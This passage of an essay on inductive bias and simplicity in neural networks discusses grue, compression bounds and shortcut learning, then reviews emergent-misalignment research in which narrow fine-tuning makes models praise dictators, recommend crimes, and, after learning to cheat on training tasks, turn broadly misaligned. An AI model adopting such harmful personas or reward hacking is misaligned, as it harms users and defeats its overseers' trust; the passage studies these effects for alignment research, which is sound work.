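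They also point out that how simple a single function is depends on how one writes it down. The size of a network's weights, for example, depends on the units of the inputs. Suppose a learner predicts *y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ and has one training example, with *x*₁ = 1, *x*₂ = 1 and *y* = 2. Gradient descent from zero weights finds the smallest weights that fit, *w*₁ = *w*₂ = 1, so the learner predicts 1 for a new case with *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0. If someone records the second input in millimetres instead of centimetres, the example has *x*₂ = 10, and the smallest weights that fit are about 0.02 and 0.2. The learner now predicts 0.02 for the same new case. So someone who defends small weights as the simple choice also has to defend the choice of units.

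### Guarantees for a single network

The best reply to Sterkenburg and colleagues is that some theorems do apply to single networks. The bound that Goldblum and colleagues used limits a network's error on new cases through the number of bits needed to describe the trained network. Zhou and colleagues (2019) and Lotfi and colleagues (2022) developed similar results, known as PAC-Bayes compression bounds. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", and "Bayes" refers to the prior probabilities that the bounds use.)

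These bounds can distinguish the two rows of the random-label table. A network that has memorized random labels for the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images needs at least about 166,000 bits, the number required to specify those labels. At that size, the bound on its error is above 100%, so it rules nothing out. If a network fits the original labels and compresses to 8,000 bits, the same bound limits its error on new images to about 24%.

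Sterkenburg and colleagues answer that the bounds are tight only if the functions that fit happen to be short in a code fixed in advance, which is an assumption about the learning problem. This seems right as an objection to treating the bounds as an explanation, since they don't show why a network that fits real data can be compressed. But it seems too strong as an objection to the guarantee, because an engineer can compress the trained network and count the bits without assuming anything about the result.

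But the guarantee still comes from counting. At most 2^K functions have codes of K bits, so a function with a short code belongs to a short list fixed before anyone saw the data. A list written in the language of grue supports the guarantee equally well. With the 30-bit program for the green forecast and the 60-bit program for the grue forecast, the bound after 1,000 green emeralds limits the error to about 11% for green and about 15% for grue. In the language with a single letter for the grue forecast, grue has the tighter bound. Neither bound covers emeralds first examined after the changeover.

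The Bayesian version of Occam's razor doesn't assume at the outset that simple hypotheses are more probable. As *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* explains, a flexible model spreads its probability over many possible observations, so it may give little to the ones that occur. If each emerald's colour is a coin flip between green and blue, ten green stones in a row have a probability of 1/1,024. If all emeralds are green, the probability is 1, so the evidence favours this hypothesis over the coin flip by a factor of 1,024. It favours grue by the same factor, because grue also gives the ten stones a probability of 1.

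In 1987, Blumer and colleagues introduced Occam algorithms, which find a rule that fits the examples and whose description isn't too much longer than that of the true rule. They proved that such algorithms learn from a manageable number of examples. Herrmann, in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor*, argues that the proof gives no reason to prefer simplicity, since it requires only that the list of rules be limited. He describes an "anti-Occam" algorithm that searches only the most complex rules and needs no more examples than an Occam algorithm.

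Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that there may be no most complex rules to search, because descriptions can be any length, and that a list is useful only if it contains the true rule or something close to it. Someone who knows nothing about the true rule can begin with the shortest descriptions and keep raising the length limit until the list includes it. If the true rule takes 20 bits, the list of all rules up to that length has about two million entries, and 176 examples are enough to be 95% confident that every rule on the list that fits them is wrong on less than a tenth of new cases. Someone who begins with complicated rules has no similar way to ensure that the list includes the true one.

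This answers the claim that an anti-Occam algorithm would do just as well, but Keinath-Esmail and Louis agree with Herrmann that Occam algorithms give no reason to believe simpler hypotheses. They regard short descriptions as a convenient way to organize the search, and they accept that any other quantity with a minimum could in principle do the same. The concession carries some weight because Louis also helped to measure the simplicity bias of networks. He and Keinath-Esmail think the main question is why the data people care about are so simple.

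### Whether the world is simple

Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three answers to that question. The most direct is that the world itself is simple. They discuss the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, who proposes that we reason from the basic principle that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. Chen accepts that nobody can ultimately justify the principle, but he argues that induction needs some basic principle and that this is a good candidate.

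In *Why Does Deep and Cheap Learning Work So Well?*, Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2017) argue from physics that networks succeed because scientists need only a tiny fraction of all functions. The formulas for the energy of a physical system, for example, tend to involve low powers of the variables, symmetries, and interactions between neighbours. There are 2^(2^*n*) functions from *n* yes-or-no inputs to a yes-or-no answer, so specifying a typical one takes 2^*n* bits. For more than 260 inputs, this exceeds the number of atoms in the universe, so no network could compute a typical function.

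Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, agree that facts about the world help explain networks' success. But they doubt that networks compute such simple functions when they sort images, and they ask how formulas from physics bear on telling dogs from cats. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) raises a broader doubt, because science finds both simplicity and complexity in the physical, biological and social world.

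Sterkenburg and colleagues object that "the world is simple" is a strong metaphysical claim, and that the success of machine learning can't be evidence for the claim if the claim is supposed to explain that success. The second objection matters less for the reliability test, which asks only for a reason to expect good predictions and allows ordinary induction from past successes. But those successes don't settle which language the world is simple in, because a world that is simple in terms of green and a world that is simple in terms of grue produce the same record up to the changeover.

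### Whether people make the data simple

The second answer is that the simplicity comes partly from how people collect, sort and standardize data. Sterkenburg and colleagues suggest that making a dataset tends to leave simple patterns in it, which a learner that can try very many patterns then finds. They don't mean that people put the patterns in by hand, since an image network receives only each pixel's colour values and has to find the patterns itself.

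The colour sensor is an example. Engineers chose a device that responds to wavelength, so a rule about colour is simple in the resulting file. If such choices explain why simple functions predict well, we have a reason to trust the simplicity bias on data that people prepared in the usual way. But the bias then does less well on the independence test, because people supplied part of the simplicity. Sterkenburg and colleagues also note that this explanation covers some data less well, such as internet text, which people hardly construct as a dataset beyond marking it as language.

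### Whether the bias suits particular domains

The third answer is to look for the reasons a bias works on a particular kind of data, rather than for a general principle. Batterman and Woodward do this for images, starting from photographs of trees, rocks and a stream that Ruderman and Bialek took in a New Jersey state park in the 1990s. Zooming in or out left the statistics of contrast unchanged. Researchers later found similar patterns in image collections as different as handwritten digits and pictures of clothes.

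Ruderman explained the pattern with a model in which cardboard shapes, painted random shades of grey, are dropped on the ground so that some cover parts of others. Brightness is constant within each shape and jumps at its edges. If the shapes have a suitable range of sizes, the picture has the same statistics at every scale. Real photographs are similar, because two nearby points usually belong to the same object and get similar light.

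Gradient descent tends to find functions with small weights, and these functions mostly change gradually. Batterman and Woodward argue that this preference works on photographs because brightness in photographs also mostly changes gradually, with sharp changes at the edges of objects. They point out that the same kinds of network, with the same preference, failed to predict the labels in the random-label experiment because the data had changed. They would also expect networks to do worse on tables of data, where neighbouring columns need not be related, and networks often do worse than decision trees there. As Teney and colleagues put it, results from algorithmic information theory make simplicity a good assumption on average, but not necessarily the best one for any particular task.

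Batterman and Woodward conclude that no ordering of hypotheses, by simplicity or anything else, is right for every kind of data. They also doubt that "simple" usefully describes what networks learn. For example, how often three pixels at fixed distances from one another are all white distinguishes digits better than the same measure for pairs of pixels. Functions that use many such combinations may be quite complicated.

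This answer has the best evidence of the three, since it identifies the feature of the data that a bias matches and predicts where the bias will fail. But on this answer, the bias's reliability depends on facts about light and objects that we learn by ordinary induction, so the bias can't justify those inductions.

The smoothness of photographs also depends on how numbers are assigned to brightness. Ruderman found that converting photographs to pure black and white barely changed the pattern, but he did not expect the pattern to survive a random reassignment of brightness values. Photographs are smooth in the numbers cameras record, where similar numbers stand for similar brightness.

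### When the simpler feature is the wrong one

Even within images, a preference for simple features can lead to wrong predictions. Researchers call an easy feature that predicts the label in training but not elsewhere a shortcut. In a common example, a network has to sort photographs into water birds and land birds. Most water birds in training appear in front of water, so the network can learn to look at the background and then misclassify a water bird on land. Shah and colleagues gave a prominent early account of the problem in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020).

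Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, try to predict when a network will move from a simple feature to a more complex one. They treat learning as a way of sending the labels to someone who already has the images. The sender first describes a rule and then corrects its predictions, so with *N* examples

total cost = bits to describe the rule + *N* × bits per label that the rule leaves over.

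The best rule has the lowest total. Suppose that a rule about colour takes 50 bits and leaves 0.6 bits per label, a rule about shape takes 2,050 bits and leaves 0.1, and a rule about watermarks takes 10,050 bits and leaves 0.02. The totals are then:

| Training examples | Colour rule | Shape rule | Watermark rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 650 | 2,150 | 10,070 |
| 10,000 | 6,050 | 3,050 | 10,250 |
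| 1,000,000 | 600,050 | 102,050 | 30,050 |

The learner favours the colour rule up to 4,000 examples, the shape rule between 4,000 and 100,000, and the watermark rule beyond 100,000. If only the shape rule still predicts the label in new surroundings, the learner ends up with the wrong rule when it has either too few examples or too many.

Marty and colleagues tested this by training networks to classify images of handwritten digits as smaller or greater than 5. The digit's colour also predicted the label in training, though less reliably than its shape, and every image had a watermark that was very informative but required memorizing arbitrary patterns. Separate experiments compared colour with shape and shape with watermarks. As the amount of data grew, networks switched from colour to shape and from shape to watermarks. The first switch took less data when colour was less reliable, and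 the second took more data when there were more watermark patterns. Across all the settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

The experiment is partly artificial, and real networks shifted gradually where the theory predicts a sudden change. Marty and colleagues also measured the length of a rule by how networks learn it, rather than in an independent language. They trained networks on data in which only one feature was informative and added up the extra prediction errors, in bits, that the networks made before they had learned it. A simple rule in this sense is one that a network learns from few examples. The high correlation therefore shows that how quickly networks learn each feature, together with its accuracy, predicts which one they will use, but not that they favour short descriptions in any language other than their own. Marty and colleagues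 suggest that earlier training on varied data would make complex features easier to learn.

In these experiments, more data can correct the preference for colour because the colour rule makes mistakes in training. If it made none, the shape rule could never make up for its longer description by making fewer mistakes, and the network would keep using colour however many examples it was trained on. Likewise, neither the green nor the grue forecast makes a mistake before the changeover, so whichever is shorter in a given language keeps exactly the same advantage however many emeralds are observed before then.

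## Experiments on which moral generalizations networks learn most easily

Moral training data can produce the same kind of tie. Suppose a network learns from 1,000 answers to medical questions, all of them harmful. The answers fit both a general rule, "give harmful advice", and a gerrymandered one, "give harmful advice on medical questions and good advice on everything else". The two rules differ only on non-medical questions, which the examples don't cover, so the topic plays the role that the date played for emeralds. Researchers can ask the network about car repairs to see which rule it extended.

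It is harder to find out why a network extended the general rule than to find out that it did. The general rule is shorter in English, but, as with grue, the other rule would be shorter in a different vocabulary. Before attributing this to simplicity, researchers would have to show that both rules fit the examples equally well and that the network had not met one of them far more often in earlier training.

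The closest evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which a language model that learns one narrow kind of bad conduct then behaves badly in general. A misaligned answer is roughly one that shows an intent to harm people or encourages illegal or unethical acts.

### How narrow bad conduct spreads

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text (pretraining) and then adjust it with smaller rounds of training (fine-tuning). Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security holes. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answers that had nothing to do with code. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions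 and 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance. The effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI with advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions, each with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer. Training on either kind of wrong answer made GPT-4o misaligned on unrelated prompts, while training on correct answers did not. A model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, and in a reasoning model that was rewarded for wrong answers but not given examples of them.

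Other groups have reproduced the result. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports it in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) gives rates of 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% for models fine-tuned on these three topics, measured on 168 prompts unrelated to them. So the models learn something closer to the general rule than to the narrow one, but they still answer most unrelated questions acceptably.

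### Forcing the narrow rule

To investigate why models learn the general change, Turner, Soligo and colleagues tried to train a model to give bad advice only on medical questions, as described in the Alignment Forum post *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*. Ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice produced bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. When they mixed in good advice on other topics, the model was still broadly misaligned with bad advice making up a sixth of the data. At one part bad advice to twelve parts good, the general misalignment disappeared, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

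A direct penalty on changes outside medicine did work. The researchers used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL = sum over possible next words of *p* × log(*p* / *q*)

The divergence is zero when the original and fine-tuned models give every word the same probability. The researchers computed it on advice in other fields and added it to the training error as a penalty. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. The penalty had to be strong. With a weaker one, a model could seem misaligned only in its medical advice, but general misalignment appeared when the researchers scaled up the change that fine-tuning had made, so training had only suppressed it.

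They then compared narrow and general versions of three kinds of fine-tuning. One adds a single list of numbers to the model's internal signals. The other two train small sets of extra weights, called LoRA adapters, while the original weights stay fixed.

- **Error and size.** The researchers rescaled each learned change to many sizes and measured the error on the medical training data. The narrow change usually had to be larger to reach its lowest error, and that error was still higher than the general version's.
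- **Noise.** They replaced each learned change *x* with √(1 − ε²)*x* + ε*y*, where *y* is random and perpendicular to *x*. At ε = 0.6, for example, 80% of *x* remains. The narrow version's error rose faster at every noise level.
- **Further training.** When they removed the penalty from a narrow model and went on training it on medical advice, it became generally misaligned.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for an easier way to reach a narrow solution. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, hoping that one would produce a model that fitted the advice equally well but behaved better elsewhere. On their largest sets of questions, the best improvement was about 4 points on a 100-point scale. The study covers only one model, one topic and one way of varying training, but it agrees with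 the finding that networks learn the narrow rule only when training deliberately favors it.

### Whether the general rule wins because it is simpler

The general version had a smaller change and a lower error, so it would win under an account like that of Marty and colleagues, which adds a penalty for a rule to a penalty for its mistakes. But unlike Goodman's two forecasts, these two models did not fit the evidence equally well. The narrow models fitted the medical answers worse, even though the narrow rule makes no mistakes on medical questions.

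One explanation in the discussion below the post is that a narrow model has to recognize medical questions and sometimes fails, which greatly increases its training error. Suppose a general model always gives the expected bad answer a probability of 0.8, while a narrow model gives it 0.9 on 95 questions out of 100 and 0.001 on the five it doesn't recognize. The narrow model's average probability is higher, at about 0.86, but its average loss is 0.64 bits, compared with 0.32 for the general model. A commenter doubted this explanation because language models are very good at recognizing medical questions and could treat doubtful cases as medical. Turner and Soligo's group left open why the general solution is more stable.

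Another commenter suggested that a change of personality is easier to learn because it applies to every input, whereas a conditional policy requires the model to learn a relation between input and output. This resembles the low-degree preference that Abbe and colleagues found. Let *m* be +1 for medical questions and −1 for others, and let *f* be +1 for a good answer and −1 for a harmful one. The general rule is *f* = −1, which has degree 0, and the narrow rule is *f* = −*m*, which has degree 1. The two rules agree on medical questions, where *m* = +1.

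As with grue, however, the two degrees swap if we record *h* = *f* × *m* instead of *f*. So a preference for low degree explains the result only if something makes the model work with *f* rather than *h*. The model was not given *f* as an input, because it was trained on words.

There is also some evidence against explaining the spread by the size of the change. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models under many settings and compared how often each behaved badly inside and outside the training topic. The rates roughly followed

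Φ⁻¹(rate outside) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate inside),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so that 16%, 50% and 84% become about −1, 0 and 1. The slope β says how strongly learning inside the topic carries over. If a pressure towards small weights produced the spread, changing the weight decay should change the slope. In the Qwen model they examined, it changed the slope by at most 0.13, and so did changing the size of the adapter. Weight decay may simply have had little time to act in short fine-tuning runs.

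Restricting which layers could change had a larger effect. For the step from medical advice to do-it-yourself advice, the slope was 0.63 when only the first three layers could change and 0.37 when only the last three could. If the rate of unsafe answers rose from 50% to 84% on medical questions, a starting rate of 16% on do-it-yourself questions would rise to about 36% with the steeper slope and 26% with the shallower one. How far the bad conduct spreads depends partly on which weights the engineers allow to change. Excessive flattery, however, spread to other topics almost completely whichever layers changed.

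### How general the general rule is

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the bad conduct spreads to prompts that resemble the training data, so the models may not have learned a general rule such as "give harmful advice". They measured how far each of 822 prompts lay from the centre of the training data in the model's internal signals before fine-tuning. The further away a prompt was, the less evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that were only instructed to be evil did not show this pattern consistently. *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (2025) similarly concludes that models fine-tuned on people's moral judgements generalize mainly from situations with similar meaning.

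If this is right, Quine's sense of similarity describes the models better than a short moral rule does, and the similarity is not purely moral. Li and Dai's group rewrote bad medical advice and other training sets as computer code, and rewrote insecure code as advice. In every case, broad misalignment was lower when the training set was in code form, by 52.5% on average. The facts and the faults in the answers stayed the same, so this is a moral example of generalization depending on how the input is coded.

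They also checked whether different bad datasets push a model in the same internal direction, as Soligo and colleagues had found earlier. A cosine similarity of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means unrelated directions.

| Model | Datasets compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
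| Qwen | bad medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | bad medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |

The unpopular tastes in the last row include a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, which harms nobody, yet fine-tuning on these tastes also causes broad misalignment. The category the model extends seems to include both dangerous advice and bad taste, so it may be closer to "answers that people would dislike" than to "wrong".

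In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a separate model on harmful answers for each combination of three topics (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization). Misalignment spread more readily to other topics than to other tasks.

Some researchers doubt that the models learn a general rule. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning partly destroys a model's ability to tell characters apart. When such models answered questionnaires in character, they chose extreme ratings more often, and their answers to the same question varied more. On this account, some of the apparent generality comes from losing this ability. The measured rates of misalignment are also uncertain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes a study in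 which the rate shifted substantially when different judges scored the same answers, and calls the cause of the spread contested. Most of these experiments use another language model as the judge. In Li and Dai's tests, the judge's scores had a rank correlation of only about 0.6 with human scores.

### Whether the bias favours good over bad

Even if networks prefer to treat all topics alike, that preference does not favor "always give good advice" over "always give harmful advice", because both rules treat all topics alike. In the notation above, they are *f* = 1 and *f* = −1, which both have degree 0 and have the same Lempel-Ziv score.

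Suppose an untrained network outputs "good" when its final total is above zero and "bad" when it is below, and the weights and any added constant in its last layer are drawn from distributions symmetric around zero. Then the network is exactly as likely to compute any moral rule as its opposite, because reversing the signs of the last layer's weights and constant reverses every verdict, and the reversed settings are as likely as the original ones. Random networks may still be biased towards uniform verdicts over gerrymandered ones, but they can't be biased towards condemning cruelty over praising it.

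Fine-tuning experiments mostly fit this picture, since good conduct also generalizes. Wang and colleagues found that training on 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment that insecure code had caused in a model. Askin and colleagues reversed the misalignment almost completely by training on good answers from nearly any combination of topic and task.

The 200 good examples that undid the effect of thousands of bad ones may only have restored an earlier state, since the model had been a well-behaved assistant before the bad fine-tuning. The result therefore does not show that good conduct is easier to learn. The speed of the reversal is also doubtful. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that realignment first seemed almost immediate, but that differences in answer length explained most of the apparent speed. With answer lengths evened out, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment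 and realignment.

Good narrow data does not always lead to good general conduct either. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on chemistry questions from Stack Exchange, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers. Both sets of answers made the models somewhat misaligned in general, although the downvoted answers had the larger effect.

What a model learned before fine-tuning can decide which end it starts from. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and varied only the text about AI systems. They then gave each model situations with two possible actions, one aligned and one misaligned. These are the shares of misaligned choices before any fine-tuning:

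| Text about AI in pretraining | Situations the added documents covered | Situations they did not cover |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The extra documents made up only about 1% of the text. Documents about well-behaved AI changed the models much more than documents about misaligned AI did, perhaps because ordinary web text already contains many stories about dangerous machines. All the models had the same architecture, so the difference came from the text.

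### What human text contributes

The general change was stable and small, requiring little adjustment to the model, but Turner and Soligo's group measured it starting from a model that had already learned from human text. If pretraining had taught the model to distinguish helpful from malicious characters, fine-tuning would only have to shift it toward the malicious one, while a rule about medicine alone would require a new distinction. The measurement would then reflect how well people's writing has entrenched the distinction between characters, in something close to Goodman's sense, rather than how short the rule is.

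Several findings support this reading. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), the later published version of the narrow-versus-general study found that the general solution was more influential on the pretraining text distribution. Wang and colleagues trained a tool on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data to separate a model's internal signals into interpretable features. One feature, which they called a "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned ones. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced similar features in four open models to web documents and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause broad misalignment, but fine-tuning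 on questions and answers made from the same content did. The stories may supply the distinction but not be enough to make a model broadly misaligned.

Nadaf looked for the distinction before any bad fine-tuning. He gave a Qwen model identical answers twice, once after describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after describing the same speaker as careful, and recorded how its internal signals differed. The differences in four unrelated fields overlapped 657 times as much as random directions would. Blocking the shared directions throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model raised it to as much as 45.4%. But the blocking also removed the narrow behaviour, so it doesn't show how to learn one without the other. The model had also been through instruction training, which, rather than pretraining, could have created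 the shared directions. All the measurements come from this one model.

The best evidence would come from changing a model's earlier training text and then giving it the same narrow training. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes such an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. Models that learned to cheat on their training tasks became broadly misaligned, but the effect disappeared when the researchers first trained them on documents that cut the conceptual link between such cheating and bad behaviour. The cheating was equally complicated with or without these documents, which changed only how the text grouped it with other conduct. In *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), training on documents created new links, so that later fine-tuning on one behaviour brought out another.

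Betley's security-course control supports the same conclusion, since the code was the same and only its apparent purpose differed. However, Nadaf's results with a smaller model weaken this evidence. The first training step on insecure code favoured misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on the educational version. But after training, the models trained on the educational version gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for those trained on insecure code.

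Broad generalization also occurs outside morality. *Behavioral Couplings* mentions a study in which fine-tuning models on outdated bird names led them to behave more broadly as if they were in the 19th century. "Things people wrote in the 19th century" has no short definition in any ordinary programming language, but such things appear together in pretraining text.

### Networks that have not learned from human text

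Askin and colleagues came closest to using no human text. They trained a small network with GPT-2's design from random weights on an artificial language. Each prompt is a sequence of made-up steps, and each task picks some of the steps as the answer. Every task has two acceptable answers, such as the last step or the first. They labelled one "aligned" and the other "misaligned", although neither is better.

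After pretraining, the network was fine-tuned to give the aligned answer in every combination of topic and task, and then to give the misaligned answer in just one. The misaligned answer spread to other combinations, especially those with similar tasks, and more widely from tasks the network had learned well. Pretraining on a larger share of misaligned answers widened the spread for a difficult task. So a narrow change can spread without any moral content, which makes it less likely that the spread in language models reveals a special sensitivity to right and wrong.

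The experiment doesn't show that a simpler grouping won, because the alignment stage had already taught the network to give all the "aligned" answers together. Fine-tuning on one misaligned answer may have partly undone that stage everywhere. Zhang and colleagues call this catastrophic forgetting and discuss it as a possible source of emergent misalignment. A revised experiment could separate these explanations by training the network, in the alignment stage, to give the first kind of answer on half the tasks and the second kind on the rest, and then reversing one task. If the other tasks also reversed, each to its own opposite, the spread would follow the network's training history and not the researchers' labels.

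A test with moral content would need pretraining text that groups conduct differently from existing text. Researchers could write many stories in which people who give harmful medical advice are honest and kind about everything else, train a network on them from random weights, and then fine-tune it on harmful medical advice alone. If the network still became harmful outside medicine, something other than the text would have to favour the general rule of being harmful everywhere. If it stayed kind outside medicine, today's models would seem to learn the general rule easily because of the stories people happen to tell. A limited search found no experiment of this kind, and none that recodes moral labels for an untrained network.

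## Whether a simpler moral generalization has more authority

Suppose researchers ran such experiments and found that networks prefer general moral rules to gerrymandered ones, whatever text they learn from. We could still ask whether anyone should follow the rules that networks prefer. To call a moral generalization privileged is to say that it has a better claim to be projected than rivals that fit the same cases, and that could mean several things:

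- The generalization is easier to learn, so a learner picks it up from fewer cases.
- It predicts people's verdicts on new cases more accurately.
- It is more likely to be morally correct.

A rule can be easy to learn and predict verdicts well without being correct, as an example from the philosopher Shelly Kagan shows. He imagines a slaveholder who finds that a rule about skin colour matches his intuitions about when a gentleman must help the victim of a whipping. A network trained on his verdicts would need few examples, since the rule uses a single feature, and would predict his next verdict well. Zhao's *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?* quotes Kagan's conclusion that finding the distinction behind one's intuitions is not enough to justify that distinction.

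An argument that simple moral rules have more authority must therefore go from ease of learning to accurate prediction, and then from accurate prediction to correctness. Some moral theorists skip prediction and argue directly from simplicity to correctness.

### Learning a moral word from finitely many cases

In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith give an argument that supports the step from learning to prediction, though they were not writing about networks. After hearing others call a limited number of acts "wrong", people can apply the word to new acts. The best explanation, they argue, is that wrong acts have something in common that learners latch onto.

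The acts may have something complicated in common. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu 2012) illustrates this with games, which Wittgenstein thought had no single feature in common. Suppose there are only four games. Games 1 and 2 share a feature F1, games 2 and 3 share F2, and games 3 and 4 share F3. None of these features belongs to all four games, but every game has F1 or F2 or F3, and Jackson, Pettit and Smith count this as a pattern.

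If people's moral verdicts follow a pattern that a finite learner can pick up from examples, a rule that nobody could learn from a manageable number of cases is a poor candidate for that pattern. A preference for easily learned rules should then help a network predict the verdicts.

However, which rules are easy to learn depends on the learner. Tsu points out that someone can follow a grue rule consistently, so a child in a community of grue speakers could also learn the community's words from finitely many cases. The argument shows at most that people's verdicts have a pattern people can learn, and networks may find a different pattern easiest.

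### The claim that moral terms follow no pattern

Moral particularists, who doubt that morality consists of principles, also doubt that there is a pattern of this kind. Jonathan Dancy argues that the same feature can count for an act in one context and against it in another. *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2016) gives the example that a remark's being funny is usually a reason to make it, but may be no reason at all if the remark is also offensive, and an especially good reason if the mood is too sombre.

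There could still be a pattern, because a rule could list the conditions under which being funny counts. But that rule would be hard for many networks to learn because it multiplies features together, and Abbe and colleagues found that common networks tend to leave out such products when they can.

John McDowell makes the more radical claim that, however many of the acts a moral word applies to we list, there may be no way to group just those acts together in non-moral words. Tsu's example is an elderly man in Chinese society who shows filial piety by putting on colourful clothes and dancing for his aged parents. A foreigner could watch several such dances and notice everything they have in common without understanding why the word applies, or what else it applies to. To extend the word correctly, he would have to share the outlook of the people who use it. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness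 and the Thick*, argues that philosophers who think a concept like courage cannot be split into a description and an evaluation must accept this no-pattern thesis, and particularism with it.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that people would then be applying one word consistently to a random assortment of acts, which seems incredible. Tsu answers that people consistently apply the word "jade" to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that differ in structure and chemistry. He adds that whether two things count as similar depends on a measure of similarity, which Jackson, Pettit and Smith don't supply. Quine tried to fill the same gap by appealing to natural selection.

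A network that accurately predicted people's moral verdicts from non-moral inputs would not settle the dispute. Its weights would amount to a rule in non-moral terms, but the rule would consist of billions of numbers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both sides agree that moral verdicts depend in some way on the non-moral facts, and that a vast list connecting situations with verdicts is not a moral principle, because it explains nothing. Dancy even suggested that neural networks could help us understand how people classify situations without principles.

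On McDowell's account, the people who use a moral word supply what unites the acts it covers. A network would then predict their verdicts well to the extent that its inductive bias resembles theirs, and a preference for simple rules would help only if people shared it. The models in the fine-tuning experiments had learned from human writing, which may have given them some of this resemblance.

Defenders of moral principles argue that wise people could not judge correctly in a wide range of new situations unless a finite number of relevant considerations interacted in regular ways. Some critics answer that nobody's moral wisdom is that reliable, and that it can fail in a completely unfamiliar situation. If so, we can expect a network's predictions to fail there too, and people's own verdicts may be no better.

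### Simplicity as evidence for a moral theory

Many moral philosophers adjust general principles and judgements about cases to each other until they fit, much as Goodman did with rules of induction. John Rawls named this method reflective equilibrium. Some also count simplicity in a theory's favour, and will give up some of their judgements to get a simpler one.

Zhao defends this practice with a probability argument. Suppose that ten kinds of act, such as breaking promises, injuring people and failing to return kindness, are all wrong. A pluralist explains these facts by separate duties. Since each kind of act could have been wrong or permitted, there were 2^10 possible combinations, and pluralism gives the actual one a probability of 1/1,024. A rival theory holds that a single feature, such as causing suffering, makes acts wrong. If there are 20 candidate features, this theory allows only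 20 combinations and gives the actual one a probability of 1/20. The facts therefore favour the single principle by about 51 to 1.

This assumes that the single principle agrees with every judgement. Suppose instead that it conflicts with some, and that each judgement has a fixed chance of being mistaken. If the other 19 features fit too badly to matter, the odds are:

| Judgements that conflict with the single principle | If 1% of judgements are mistaken | If 10% are mistaken |
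|---|---|---|
| none | 46 to 1 for the principle | 18 to 1 for it |
| one | 2 to 1 against | 2 to 1 for |
| two | about 210 to 1 against | 4.5 to 1 against |

When a simpler theory conflicts with one of our moral judgements, whether it is still the better theory depends on how far we trust our judgements. Zhao uses this to explain a disagreement between W. D. Ross and Michael Huemer. Ross thought our basic duties are self-evident, and he accepted a list of several separate ones rather than "a hastily reached simplicity". Huemer thinks many moral intuitions come from bias or from how a case is described, so he is willing to revise more of them.

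The argument is a good reason to take simple theories seriously, but it gives no reason to prefer "causes suffering" to "causes suffering if examined before 2030, and relieves it otherwise". As with green and grue, the evidence supports both equally, and the argument takes any starting preference between them as given.

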